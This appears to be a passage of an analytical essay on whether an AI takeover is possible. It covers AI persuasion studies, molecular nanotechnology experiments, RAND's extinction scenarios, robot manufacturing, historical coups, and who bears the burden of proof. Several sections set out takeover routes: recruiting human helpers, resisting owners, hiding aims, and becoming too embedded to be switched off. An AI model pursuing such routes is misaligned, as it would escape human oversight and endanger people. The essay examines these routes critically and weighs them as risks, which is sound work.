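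AI also persuaded people in decisions about small sums of money. In the study with the debaters, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, though neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shoppers picked a sponsored book 22 percent of the time in the baseline condition, close to chance, and 61 percent of the time when a chatbot tried to persuade them.

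All of these actions require very little sacrifice, so they don't show that AI could talk someone into a crime. The petition result does suggest that an AI looking for helpers would do better to search for sympathetic people than to convert hostile ones, which makes it less reassuring that people rarely change their minds.

### A whole population

Real campaigns persuade far fewer people than these experiments might suggest. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. They found two rare exceptions. In the first, a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. In the second, campaigns contacted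 voters long before the election and measured the effect immediately, but that effect faded.

This finding is well supported for human campaigns, but it doesn't necessarily apply to every persuader. Even human campaigns can do better with good targeting. In *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading*, Kalla and Broockman describe an organization that used early experiments to find persuadable voters and gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report experiments with 19,145 people in which seven leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

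The difficulty is getting voters to talk to a chatbot. According to the Chinese site Huxiu, summarizing a news feature in *Science*, only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. At that rate, a campaign that invited ten million voters would get about 91,000 conversations. If each conversation moved a voter by 4 points, the average shift across all ten million would be less than 0.04 points, and most of it would be gone after a month.

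A company with a popular chatbot can reach people much more easily, because hundreds of millions already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Small nudges in many conversations might add up, especially on questions where people have no firm view. Scientific American reports that the largest shift in the voter experiments was on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics, rather than on a candidate. But nobody knows whether repeated nudges accumulate or fade as single ones do, and rival campaigns with their own AI could cancel them out.

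Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in the real world and found none. This is weaker evidence than a field experiment, because covert persuasion leaves few traces and the best models are new. It is still some evidence, since every campaign would want a tool that could reliably swing elections.

The campaign version of the claim has no precedent. Effective persuasive conversations and chatbots with huge audiences both exist, but nobody has shown that combining them sways an electorate. A field trial could test this by randomly assigning whole districts to an AI campaign or the best available human one and comparing the votes. A clear win for the AI would be the first precedent, while another average effect of zero would extend Kalla and Broockman's finding to AI campaigns.

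### Can a machine talk anyone into anything?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives a psychological reason to doubt mind control. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people evolved to be careful about what others tell them, because believing everything would have left them open to exploitation and believing nothing would have made them miss useful information. They reject a message that clashes with what they already think unless they trust the speaker or hear good arguments. Changing people's minds, he writes, takes "long-established, carefully maintained trust, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments" (quoted in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*). He told 80,000 Hours that mass persuasion almost never changes public opinion much.

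Some of the AI experiments fit this account. Conspiracy believers responded to good evidence, and people whom an AI had talked into a conspiracy theory dropped it when a second conversation corrected the false claims. Other results suggest that people are less careful with machines. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. The paper's example is whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, so people may well be more careful when more is at stake.

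Mercier's account also allows for persuasion by machines, because it lists the conditions under which people do change their minds. A machine could offer arguments and expertise and, with enough time, build or fake trust. The reviewer at Traditions of Conflict thinks Mercier underestimates how well manipulators already do this.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes romance fraud compounds where trafficked workers keep up dozens of online relationships at once, building trust before the fraud. In a seven-day experiment, participants trusted an AI partner more than a human one, and 46 percent did what the AI asked, while 18 percent did what the human asked.

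Cult leaders have obtained far more than money from their followers. In 1978 more than 900 people died at Jim Jones's settlement in Guyana, many of them after drinking poison on his orders. But Jones had years to work on his followers, an isolated camp and armed guards, and most of the adults had chosen to join him. Mercier told Upworthy Science that the audience's state of mind and material conditions matter more than a leader's powers of persuasion. Fraudsters can also make a living from the small share of people who respond. These cases show that some people will do almost anything for a persuader who has enough time, but not that nearly everyone would. That is still worrying if a machine needs only a few helpers.

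The mechanism that explains AI's advantage in conversation doesn't imply mind control either. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points. In that study's data, the effect grew with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each further tripling should add about the same amount. At that rate, moving people by 50 points would take hundreds of thousands of claims in one conversation. Even at full speed, the AI won over only 48 percent of those who had initially opposed a policy, and they lost nothing by changing sides.

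The claim that today's models can control someone's mind in a short text conversation conflicts with these measurements. There is no known mechanism by which a more capable machine, given months of contact, could talk a forewarned and unwilling person into doing something they think is terrible. But psychologists have not established a limit on persuasion that would rule this out, and Mercier's evidence comes from human persuaders.

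Longer experiments would help. *Talk2AI* (2026) followed people through four weeks of conversations with AI, but on topics such as climate change and math anxiety. A closer test would pay people to keep a secret, warn them that a machine will try to get it out of them, and let it try for several months. If most of them revealed the secret, mind control would look much more plausible. If the machine's success rate leveled off at a few percent, Mercier's account would have passed a test that human persuaders could not provide.

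## Whether a physical takeover is physically and practically possible

A machine that can persuade or hire people can use their hands, but taking control of the physical world would require much more than a few helpers. The process has at least five steps, and a takeover that failed at any of them would fail altogether:

| Step | What already happens | What nobody has seen | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
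| Survive and make copies | Engineers routinely copy AI models between data centers | A leading model keeping itself running for long against its owners' wishes | No precedent |
| Gain money and access | Criminals steal money and passwords online, and AI models find flaws in software | An AI system doing this on a large scale for its own ends | No precedent |
| Act on matter | Software directs delivery drivers, and robots do narrow factory jobs | Robots that can do most physical work | No precedent |
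| Overcome resistance | Small groups of people have seized whole countries | A machine doing the same | No precedent |
| Maintain a supply of power and chips | Human workers run power grids and chip factories | Either industry running for long without people | No precedent with human workers, no known mechanism without them |

One proposed technology, molecular nanotechnology, would make the last three steps much easier, because tiny machines could build whatever the AI needed. Critics often call it scientifically impossible, so it is a good case for distinguishing what chemistry forbids from what nobody knows how to do.

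### Drexler's assemblers and Smalley's fingers

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. In the 1980s the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed *molecular assemblers*, devices that would hold a reactive molecule, press it against a chosen spot and pull away, leaving some of its atoms behind, a process called mechanosynthesis. His book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes desktop factories in which computers, conveyors and tiny positioning arms build products, potentially including more factories, with every atom in its intended place. Drexler calculated that with suitable molecules, each arm could perform about a million reactions a second as reliably as a computer switches bits.

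Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought assemblers were physically impossible, and he had two well-known objections. The "fat fingers" problem is that a reaction involves many atoms at once, and an assembler that controlled each of them would need more fingers than could fit in the space. The "sticky fingers" problem is that atoms would stick to the fingers and not come off.

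The two men debated this in letters that Baum (2003) published as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler replied that he had never proposed the fingers Smalley described. He argued that the atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbors, so a tool only has to position the molecule, and that enzymes and ribosomes show this can work. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that nothing that works in water can make a silicon crystal or steel. Drexler said his factories would contain no enzymes, because a machine that controls which molecules meet can prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would work reliably.

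Smalley named no law of nature that assemblers would break. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, argues that sticky fingers can't be a fundamental problem, because ribosomes build a useful range of precise structures in every living cell. This refutes the general objection, but not Smalley's narrower claim that few reactions would work without water and enzymes. That claim was a prediction about experiments that hardly anyone had tried.

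### What living cells show

A ribosome builds a protein by joining amino acids in the order that genetic instructions specify. In bacteria it adds 15 to 40 amino acids a second, according to Freitas and Merkle, and gets about one in 2,000 wrong. At that error rate, 86 percent of proteins with 300 amino acids contain no mistakes. Very roughly, a ribosome could make its own weight in protein in five to twelve minutes.

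Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely on this kind of evidence. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their book argues that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the book, they point out that algae are already solar-powered factories about a micron wide, and that their population can double in less than a day.

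Some proponents of AI catastrophe arguments consider biology a lower limit on what engineers could achieve. Evolution rarely reaches a design unless each small change along the way is useful. It also builds mostly with proteins, whose folded shapes depend on forces far weaker than the bonds in diamond. An engineer could avoid both restrictions, much as aircraft designers built machines that carry ten thousand times as much as a bird.

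Cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves, but not that dry machines made of diamond could, or that such machines would outcompete cells in the wild. The forum post *Grey goo is unlikely* argues that they would face many of the same limits as cells. For example, a tiny machine can't keep one part much hotter than another, and one made largely of a rare element would soon run short of it, as algae often run short of iron.

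### From simulations to experiments

Yudkowsky calls the machines he has in mind "diamondoid bacteria". *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, traces the phrase to a 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky and then looks at what happened when researchers tried to build Drexler-style machines from diamond.

Freitas and Merkle led the main attempt to develop nanofactories, starting in the early 2000s and aiming for commercial ones by 2030. They simulated a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Titotal compares the task to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to a wall and then ripping your hand away. In one paper's simulations, the best tool failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five, though a later paper reported that it always succeeded.

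Only one team, Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham, tried experiments, and it gave up on diamond after ten months. The surface is so hard to image that the group could not have told whether an atom had landed on it. Titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all, but did not say that physics forbids them.

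Part of his account is now out of date. He wrote that placing a single pair of carbon atoms had turned out to be too hard. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, did it on silicon. They work for the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, and Freitas and Merkle are among the coauthors. The procedure, which takes place at 4 kelvins, goes like this:

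1. Remove two hydrogen atoms from a hydrogen-coated silicon surface, which leaves two reactive silicon atoms.
2. Remove a protective iodine atom from a tool molecule that carries a pair of carbon atoms.
3. Bring the surface and the tool together until the carbon bonds to the silicon.
4. Pull them apart, so that the bond between the carbon and the tool breaks.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. The team arranged 18 carbon atoms in an X and also added carbon to pairs already in place, making chains of four.

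In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that the same tool was less reliable on bare silicon, where it left its carbon behind only 54 percent of the time. They then made a tool for removing silicon atoms, with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of a germanium atom. It succeeded in all 163 attempts. Smalley was therefore wrong that such precise chemistry always needs a liquid and something like an enzyme. He could still be right that the list of reliable reactions is short, since these experiments add only a few.

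A nanofactory is still a long way off. An eight-carbon pattern took four transfers, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent, so the chance of all four succeeding was about 70 percent. One design in the style of *Nanosystems*, a gear, has about 3,500 atoms. At two atoms per transfer it would need 1,750 transfers, and each would have to succeed 99.96 percent of the time, about the accuracy of a ribosome, to give an even chance of a perfect gear. Error correction would relax the requirement, and Blue and colleagues have begun correcting errors by removing stray silicon atoms. But every transfer uses up a tool molecule made by conventional chemistry, and nobody has shown how such a system could make its own tools.

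Researchers have now placed atoms by mechanical force. No one knows how a dry factory could copy itself, because many of the steps between placing atoms and building such a factory are missing, but no established result in chemistry rules it out.

### Would a superhuman AI find the missing steps?

Titotal's estimate covers research at its present pace. When he considered AI, he looked only about a decade ahead and assumed there would be no intelligence explosion. Several readers objected that this excludes the scenario in dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence could work out the technology, because they think the problem mostly requires reasoning and don't expect the testing to take long. They acknowledge that a technology can be physically possible without early superhuman AI being able to build it.

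Neither side has calculated in detail how long superhuman AI would need to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology, so "a year or two" and "sixty years" are both guesses. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Cotra's prediction that superhuman AI agents would probably develop such technologies within a year or two. It replies that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has worked out how difficult particular inventions would be for it. Someone could assume, say, a billion AI workers as good as the best human experts, and estimate how long they would need for a given invention.

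The supplement says that the book's argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology, and its takeover scenario leaves nanotechnology out. One of titotal's readers thought proponents should still become a little less confident when a favorite example fails. The reader compared them to someone who keeps warning that a ship's boilers will explode. If an expert shows that the boilers are sound, it is too easy to say that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. Another reader replied that the boilers were only an example of what a clever saboteur might do. The first reader has the stronger argument, because people usually illustrate a claim with the example they find most convincing. But the drop in confidence should be small if the other routes to a takeover are plausible on their own.

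### RAND's attempt to rule out extinction

In 2025 a team at RAND, an American research organization that advised on nuclear strategy during the Cold War, studied some of those other routes. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and counted only the death of every human as extinction.

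They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI fired every warhead in the world. An engineered pandemic was a plausible extinction threat, but a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and some communities would isolate themselves. Ordinary global warming would not be enough, though a huge, hidden effort to produce much stronger greenhouse gases could be. In every case, the AI would have to meet four conditions:

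- It has the objective of causing extinction.
- It controls the physical systems that create the threat.
- It can persuade people to help and can hide what it is doing for long enough.
- It can keep operating after society collapses.

Vermeer thinks it would be immensely difficult for AI to cause human extinction, but that it is "not absurd" to say it could. His team, which described itself as skeptical, looked for reasons extinction could not happen. It found large practical obstacles but no scientific law that would rule it out.

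*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an AI wouldn't have to limit itself to three methods. More importantly, it argues that an AI could take control without killing everyone and then do as it liked indefinitely. This is a fair criticism of the RAND study as a guide to catastrophe in general, since permanent loss of control is also a catastrophe. It also changes the fourth condition, because an AI that ruled people instead of killing them could leave them at work in the power stations.

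### A trial with novices

An AI without robots has to work through people, so it matters how well AI can guide someone through unfamiliar physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of this. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks. Half could use the internet and leading AI models, and the other half could use only the internet.

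Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. However, people with AI tended to get further through the individual steps. A pooled analysis of the tasks gave an estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

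The trial is good evidence that AI models in the summer of 2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they made no difference. The researchers had expected 19 percent of the internet group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The trial ended in August 2025, more than a year and several generations of models ago, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

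Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The trial is better evidence about ordinary beginners because it measured people's hands-on performance. But it can't show what a determined user, or a trained person directed by a late-2026 model, could do.

### Robots and the factories that make them

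AI systems are still far from running a factory alone, as GPT-6.2 Astra's failures with a simulated humanoid robot suggest. Reliability is a large part of the problem. A robot that packs a part correctly 96 percent of the time has only about a 13 percent chance of getting through 50 attempts in a row without a failure. A worker on a staffed production line can pick up a dropped part, but a factory with no workers would need machines that notice and fix every kind of failure, including their own breakdowns. Even a near-perfect score on one packing task would be little evidence that machines could do this.

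Another obstacle is the time needed to build enough robots. *The industrial explosion* points out that a company with a powerful AI system can run millions of copies at once, but producing millions of humanoid robots will take years even after someone perfects one. It therefore predicts that physical growth will start later than software growth and be slower. Physical growth would begin with AI directing human workers, then move to robot factories and finally to nanotechnology.

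Nautilus' *A reality check on superhuman AI* criticizes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for imagining robot factories that quickly cover the Nevada desert. Somebody would have to mine and transport the materials for these factories, and every supplier of every component would have to expand. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that he expects superintelligent systems to create a robot economy within months by converting car factories, as governments converted civilian industry in wartime.

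The wartime record supports the claim that industry can be converted, but not the claimed speed. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and reached its target of one aircraft an hour only in 1944, even with government support and a large workforce. Better planning might have shortened this time. But a thousandfold increase in robots takes ten doublings, which would take ten years if the number doubles every year, or seven months if it doubles every three weeks. Epoch AI mentions an analysis by Damon Binder in which an economy with plenty of robot labor could double a simple solar power system in weeks. Nobody has done the same analysis for chips, whose supply chains are among the most complicated in the world.

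### Whether the planner has to hurry

Experiments also take time, however clever the planner. Titotal notes that people have to order parts, prepare samples and work out what went wrong. The work on silicon supports this. Either of two bonds in the carbon-placing tool can break, and their calculated strengths, 5.18 and 5.21 electron volts, are so close that Blue and colleagues couldn't reliably predict the outcome and had to try it a few hundred times.

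A better planner would still waste less time. An expert in imaging might have warned the nanofactory project against using diamond from the start, and an AI with every expert's knowledge might make fewer mistakes of that kind. So the objection rules out a new technology that works as soon as an AI thinks of it, but not one that arrives much sooner than people expect.

The time needed for experiments and factories is also less of an obstacle if the takeover is slow, because a machine that nobody tries to stop could wait years for them. In a question-and-answer session with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky imagines a civilization of a billion John von Neumanns that starts out with only an internet connection. He says they would want a physical presence of their own rather than work through human hands, but human hands would be available to begin with. Companies and governments might also hand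 over much of what a machine needed by putting AI in charge of factories, networks and weapons because it does the work better.

A slow takeover would give people years to notice and object, so it would succeed only if the machine hid its aims for all that time or if people came to depend on it so heavily that they could no longer switch it off. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) calls the questions behind their case unsettled, which is a weaker criticism than calling a takeover impossible.

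### Conquests and coups as precedents

History has many examples of a small force taking control of a large population. The Existential Risk Observatory cites the Netherlands, a country of nine million people that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150, about one person in 8,000. The example leaves out the more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who had died in the fighting and the German army already in the country. But it shows that a conqueror only has to convince people that further resistance is useless.

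In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor, who ruled perhaps ten million people. Pizarro had steel and horses, but he arrived just after a civil war, and his later campaigns depended on thousands of local allies. An AI might likewise exploit existing divisions and let one group of people use it against another. Coups need even less force, because the plotters take over an army and a government that already work. Coups fail when those institutions do not obey the plotters. In August 1991 the plotters in Moscow included the heads of the Soviet army and the KGB, but their coup collapsed within three days, after troops failed to storm the Russian parliament.

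These cases are good evidence that overcoming resistance doesn't require overwhelming numbers or new physics, but weaker evidence that a machine could do it. We remember successful conquests better than failed ones, and every conqueror so far has been human, with soldiers who could see, walk and eat what they found. Unlike Pizarro's men, an AI would start out running on chips that belong to its opponents, in buildings they can enter and on power they can cut off, and it would have to keep those chips running throughout the struggle. It could reduce that weakness by spreading copies across many countries, or by making itself so useful that turning it off would also shut down hospitals and banks.

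## What “no law of physics forbids it” proves

When RAND's researchers looked for a reason AI could not cause human extinction, they found large practical obstacles but no scientific law that ruled it out. Proponents of the catastrophe argument often say something similar to people who call its claims science fiction: no law of physics forbids it. Applied to superhuman intelligence, the argument goes like this:

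1. Something is physically impossible only if a law of nature forbids it.
2. No law of nature forbids a machine that beats the best human teams at most of the work that matters for power.
3. So such a machine is possible.

People also conclude from these premises that engineers could build the machine if they had the right knowledge, and that somebody probably will. Both claims are stronger than the conclusion that the machine is possible, which is the only one that follows directly.

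Even that conclusion is slightly uncertain, because physicists can say only that no *known* law forbids the machine. In 1800 no known law forbade traveling faster than light, because Newton's mechanics has no speed limit. Relativity introduced that limit in 1905.

The defense works best against a critic who says superhuman machines are impossible. That critic has to name a law or theorem that rules them out, and none of the usual candidates, such as the Landauer limit or Gödel's theorems, does.

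The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made a related point in 1962. According to his first law, a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, while one who calls it impossible is very probably wrong. One of his examples was the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued shortly before the Wright brothers flew that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could produce a practical flying machine.

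Clarke's law is weak evidence because Clarke chose examples in which the scientists were wrong. Distinguished physicists have correctly called perpetual motion impossible for well over a century. Isaac Asimov later added that when the public fervently supports an idea that distinguished scientists reject, the scientists are probably right.

### From possible to achievable

The best argument that people can achieve whatever physics allows comes from Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*. He wants to rewrite physics as a theory of which transformations something can cause and which it cannot. He calls each transformation a task, such as turning clay into bricks. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it and how well it could keep the ability to do so again. He then argues that people could perform any possible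 task if they had the right knowledge:

1. Suppose a task is possible, but some obstacle stops people from performing it.
2. If the obstacle is only a lack of knowledge or wealth, more knowledge or wealth would remove it.
3. If the obstacle would remain whatever anyone knew, then a statement that it must always remain would be a law of nature.
4. That law would make the task impossible, which contradicts the first step.

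An obvious complaint is that this is a tautology, because it amounts to "if we know how to solve a problem, we know how to solve it." Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* replies that Deutsch is really claiming that the laws of physics are the only barriers. That claim has some content, since it rules out, for example, a cure for aging that physics allows but humans could never discover. But the argument for it counts every permanent obstacle as a law, so it can't help anyone work out which obstacles are permanent.

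The absence of a physical law forbidding a task also leaves open whether anyone can get the materials. Making bricks is easier when somebody delivers the clay than when you have to find it. Deutsch calls a task "pharaonic" if it includes finding the materials, after the biblical pharaoh who made the Israelites find their own. He accepts that whether such a task is possible depends partly on local conditions.

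The knowledge may be out of reach too, because an obstacle that can be overcome in principle can still outlast humanity. Anyone with the right 128-bit key can open an encrypted file in a moment, but without it, a computer that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all. This is consistent with Deutsch's claim, in Horgan's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that only the laws of physics put an insuperable obstacle in the way of creating knowledge.

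Deutsch himself rejects the catastrophe argument. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he says he is sure people will build AGI one day, but he calls runaway growth one of the least plausible parts of the doom scenario. He argues that a machine would need experiments to improve its hardware, and that experiments take time however fast it thinks. He considers the fear of AI doom a passing fad. He thinks the most plausible danger is a slave revolt, because AGIs would be people with rights and making them work for us would be slavery.

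Deutsch also sees no sign of AGI yet. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, he says the sign would be a theory that explains what general intelligence is, not anything a machine did. This is a poor test of danger, because AI can gain powerful abilities without such a theory. Claude, for example, supplied many of the decisive steps in the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026.

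### From achievable to likely

*The Problem* predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if companies build smarter-than-human AI this decade. That prediction needs much more support than the absence of a law of physics forbidding it, because physics allows many things that never happen. Deutsch notes that the parts of a car could in principle assemble themselves through the random jostling of molecules, but they would rust long before they did. People also abandon projects that could have worked. From 1958 to 1965, American engineers worked on Project Orion, a spacecraft designed to be propelled by a series of nuclear explosions. The project ended after a 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space and the funding ran out.

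The laws of physics also permit a superintelligence that stays safe. Deutsch (2007) uses the same principle in *About Whether Solutions in General Are Possible* to argue for optimism, saying that solutions always exist and that no law of physics stops human improvement at some fixed point. Physics permits AI either to take control by 2050 or not to. If being physically possible made an outcome more likely than not, both outcomes would be more likely than not, which is impossible because their probabilities add up to 100 percent.

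If Deutsch is right, people can learn both how to build a superintelligence and how to keep it safe, but we can't infer from his principle which they will learn first.

Nielsen raises several questions we would have to answer to get from "possible" to "likely". He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple way to destroy the world. His example is ice-nine, the substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches at room temperature. Whether such a recipe exists depends on physics and on what people can already make. If one exists, we can still hope that a superintelligence won't find it, that safeguards will keep it from people, or that nobody will want to use it. Nielsen doubts we can rely on any of these hopes, but he presents this as an intuition, not as something that follows from physics.

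A skeptic can therefore accept that physics allows superhuman machines and still reject the conclusion. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski does this in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk that lists six premises behind Bostrom's argument:

1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain is made of ordinary matter, so people could in principle copy what it does.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level.
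4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics.
6. It would want to improve itself, and could do so again and again.

Cegłowski says nobody knows whether the smartest possible mind would be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart. His objections are mostly about what a clever machine could do and what it would want. On what it could do, he says that Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns lost a campaign against emus in the 1930s. On what it would want, he says that the smartest person he ever met spent his time smoking cannabis and playing *World of Warcraft*.

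The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* answers that a program with an internet connection could hire someone to catch the cat. It adds that companies can make money from machines that solve a wide range of problems, but not from machines that only play games. These are good replies to anyone reassured by the cat or the roommate, but they don't show that a takeover is likely, and Cegłowski's position remains consistent with physics.

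### What the existence of brains proves

An existing example is stronger evidence that something is possible than the absence of a known law against it. Human brains have human-level intelligence, so no law of physics, known or undiscovered, forbids it.

This doesn't quite prove that a computer could have it. Deutsch fills the gap with his conjecture that a universal computer can perform any computation a physical object can. Pinker accepts that a suitable program exists in theory, but says engineers won't get to AGI just by building a universal computer. Deutsch agrees, and says the main thing missing is knowing what to program.

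The human brain is less useful as an example for intelligence above the human level. Cegłowski's talk compares the brain to a cheetah, which might once have seemed as fast as anything could be, although we now have motorcycles. But the cheetah proves only that its own speed is possible. Showing that a motorcycle could go faster required other evidence, such as what engines could do.

Human organizations also exist, and they can do far more than one person. If engineers could build a program as capable as one Manhattan Project scientist, run a hundred thousand copies to match the project's workforce, and get them to cooperate as well as people do, they would have roughly the project's brainpower, though no copy would be smarter than a human.

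Deutsch doubts that copies would add much. He told Sana that people are valuable because they differ, and that exact clones would compete for the same job. He is right about jobs that only one person can fill, but a hospital with ten identical surgeons can operate on ten patients at once. Copies could also learn different subjects.

Machines can also gain far more experience than a person. MIRI imagines a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years, which comes to 100,000 visits. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) handles about that many in 3.6 hours. A machine that learned from a year of NHS records would have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of one doctor's experience.

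In Patel's *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argues that speed and memory are the only hardware differences that matter. He thinks AGIs and people can have all the same kinds of thought, and that people could keep up by adding the same faster hardware to their own minds. Patel doubts that anyone could expand a brain so easily. This doubt is reasonable because Deutsch relies on a technology that physics allows but nobody knows how to build, while engineers already know how to add chips to a data center.

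The evidence that machines can surpass the best human thinking is mainly that they already do so at some tasks, such as chess and much of mathematics, and that food and childbirth limited the human brain. Brains are not evidence that a machine could have ideas no human could ever understand, but most of what the catastrophe argument needs could come from speed, numbers and experience.

### Who has to prove what

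Skeptics usually ask for proof that AI will cause a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn this around and ask skeptics to explain how humanity will survive. Their argument for catastrophe has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They describe four main ways in which one of these could turn out to be false over the next few thousand years, and find a problem with each:

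| How humanity survives | The problem |
|---|---|
| Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough | AI is improving quickly, and even millions of merely human-level systems could be dangerous |
| Humanity bans the research | Developers are in a race, and the ban would have to be worldwide |
| Powerful AI systems have no goal that leads them to destroy humanity | They would compete with people for resources and resist human control |
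| People detect and disable any system that has such a goal | Fallible safety tools would have to keep working for thousands of years |

This is a fair challenge to someone who is sure that AI is safe, because that person must have some reason to expect survival and should be able to defend it. It is less fair to someone who isn't convinced either way. Cegłowski imagines visitors who warn that a UFO will arrive in two years. They could also demand to know how we plan to survive, but we wouldn't owe them an answer until they gave us a reason to believe in the UFO.

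MIRI agrees that an idea's strangeness is some evidence against it, but says strangeness matters much less once the arguments are available. Many people before the Wright brothers had wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the brothers for that reason would have lost. The warning about AI also has better support than the one about the UFO, since AI systems already exist and are improving quickly. This evidence is a good reason to listen to the warning, and it doesn't depend on shifting the burden of proof.

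The four survival stories also omit some possibilities. A hostile AI might escape detection and still fail because a rival system stopped it or it couldn't maintain its power supply. And people may survive in a way nobody can yet describe. Deutsch says in Walker's dialogue that nobody in 1900 would have said that the key to generating electricity in 2000 lay in the uranium atom. Nielsen similarly warns against confusing "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution". He grew up worrying about the ozone hole, which an international treaty has since largely addressed.

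Skeptics who demand a detailed story of the catastrophe are also asking for something hard to provide, and Nielsen gives three reasons why. Publishing a workable plan for destroying humanity would be dangerous. A convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster. And if people can describe a plan in full, it doesn't take superhuman intelligence to think of it. The lack of a detailed story is therefore weak evidence against the risk. But Nielsen adds that these difficulties would exist even if the fear were baseless, so they aren't evidence for it either.

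Deutsch complains that skeptics can't win once they name a probability, because if they admit even a one-in-a-million chance of doom, the other side can say that this is far too high and that everyone must do whatever it takes to avoid it. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball objects to the whole debate. He argues that the AI industry has set its terms, and that the real answer to the industry's warnings should address this framing, not the probabilities. The industry's interests are a reason for caution about its employees' testimony, but they don't show which premise is false. Ball himself says that Bostrom and Hawking gave similar warnings years ago.

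It is more reasonable for each side to support its own claim. Someone who says "impossible" should name the law of physics that forbids it, and someone who says "likely" or "safe" should give evidence about what people will build and how it will behave. Someone who is undecided doesn't have to prove anything.

Deciding whether to build a dangerous machine is different from deciding what to believe about it, because its builders put everyone else at risk. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere by fusing nitrogen nuclei. No law forbade the reaction, and each fusion would release energy, so they had to calculate whether it could sustain itself. They found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could trust the answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly well understood. AI developers have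 no comparable theory of how a superhuman system would behave.

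## Turning a classification into a probability

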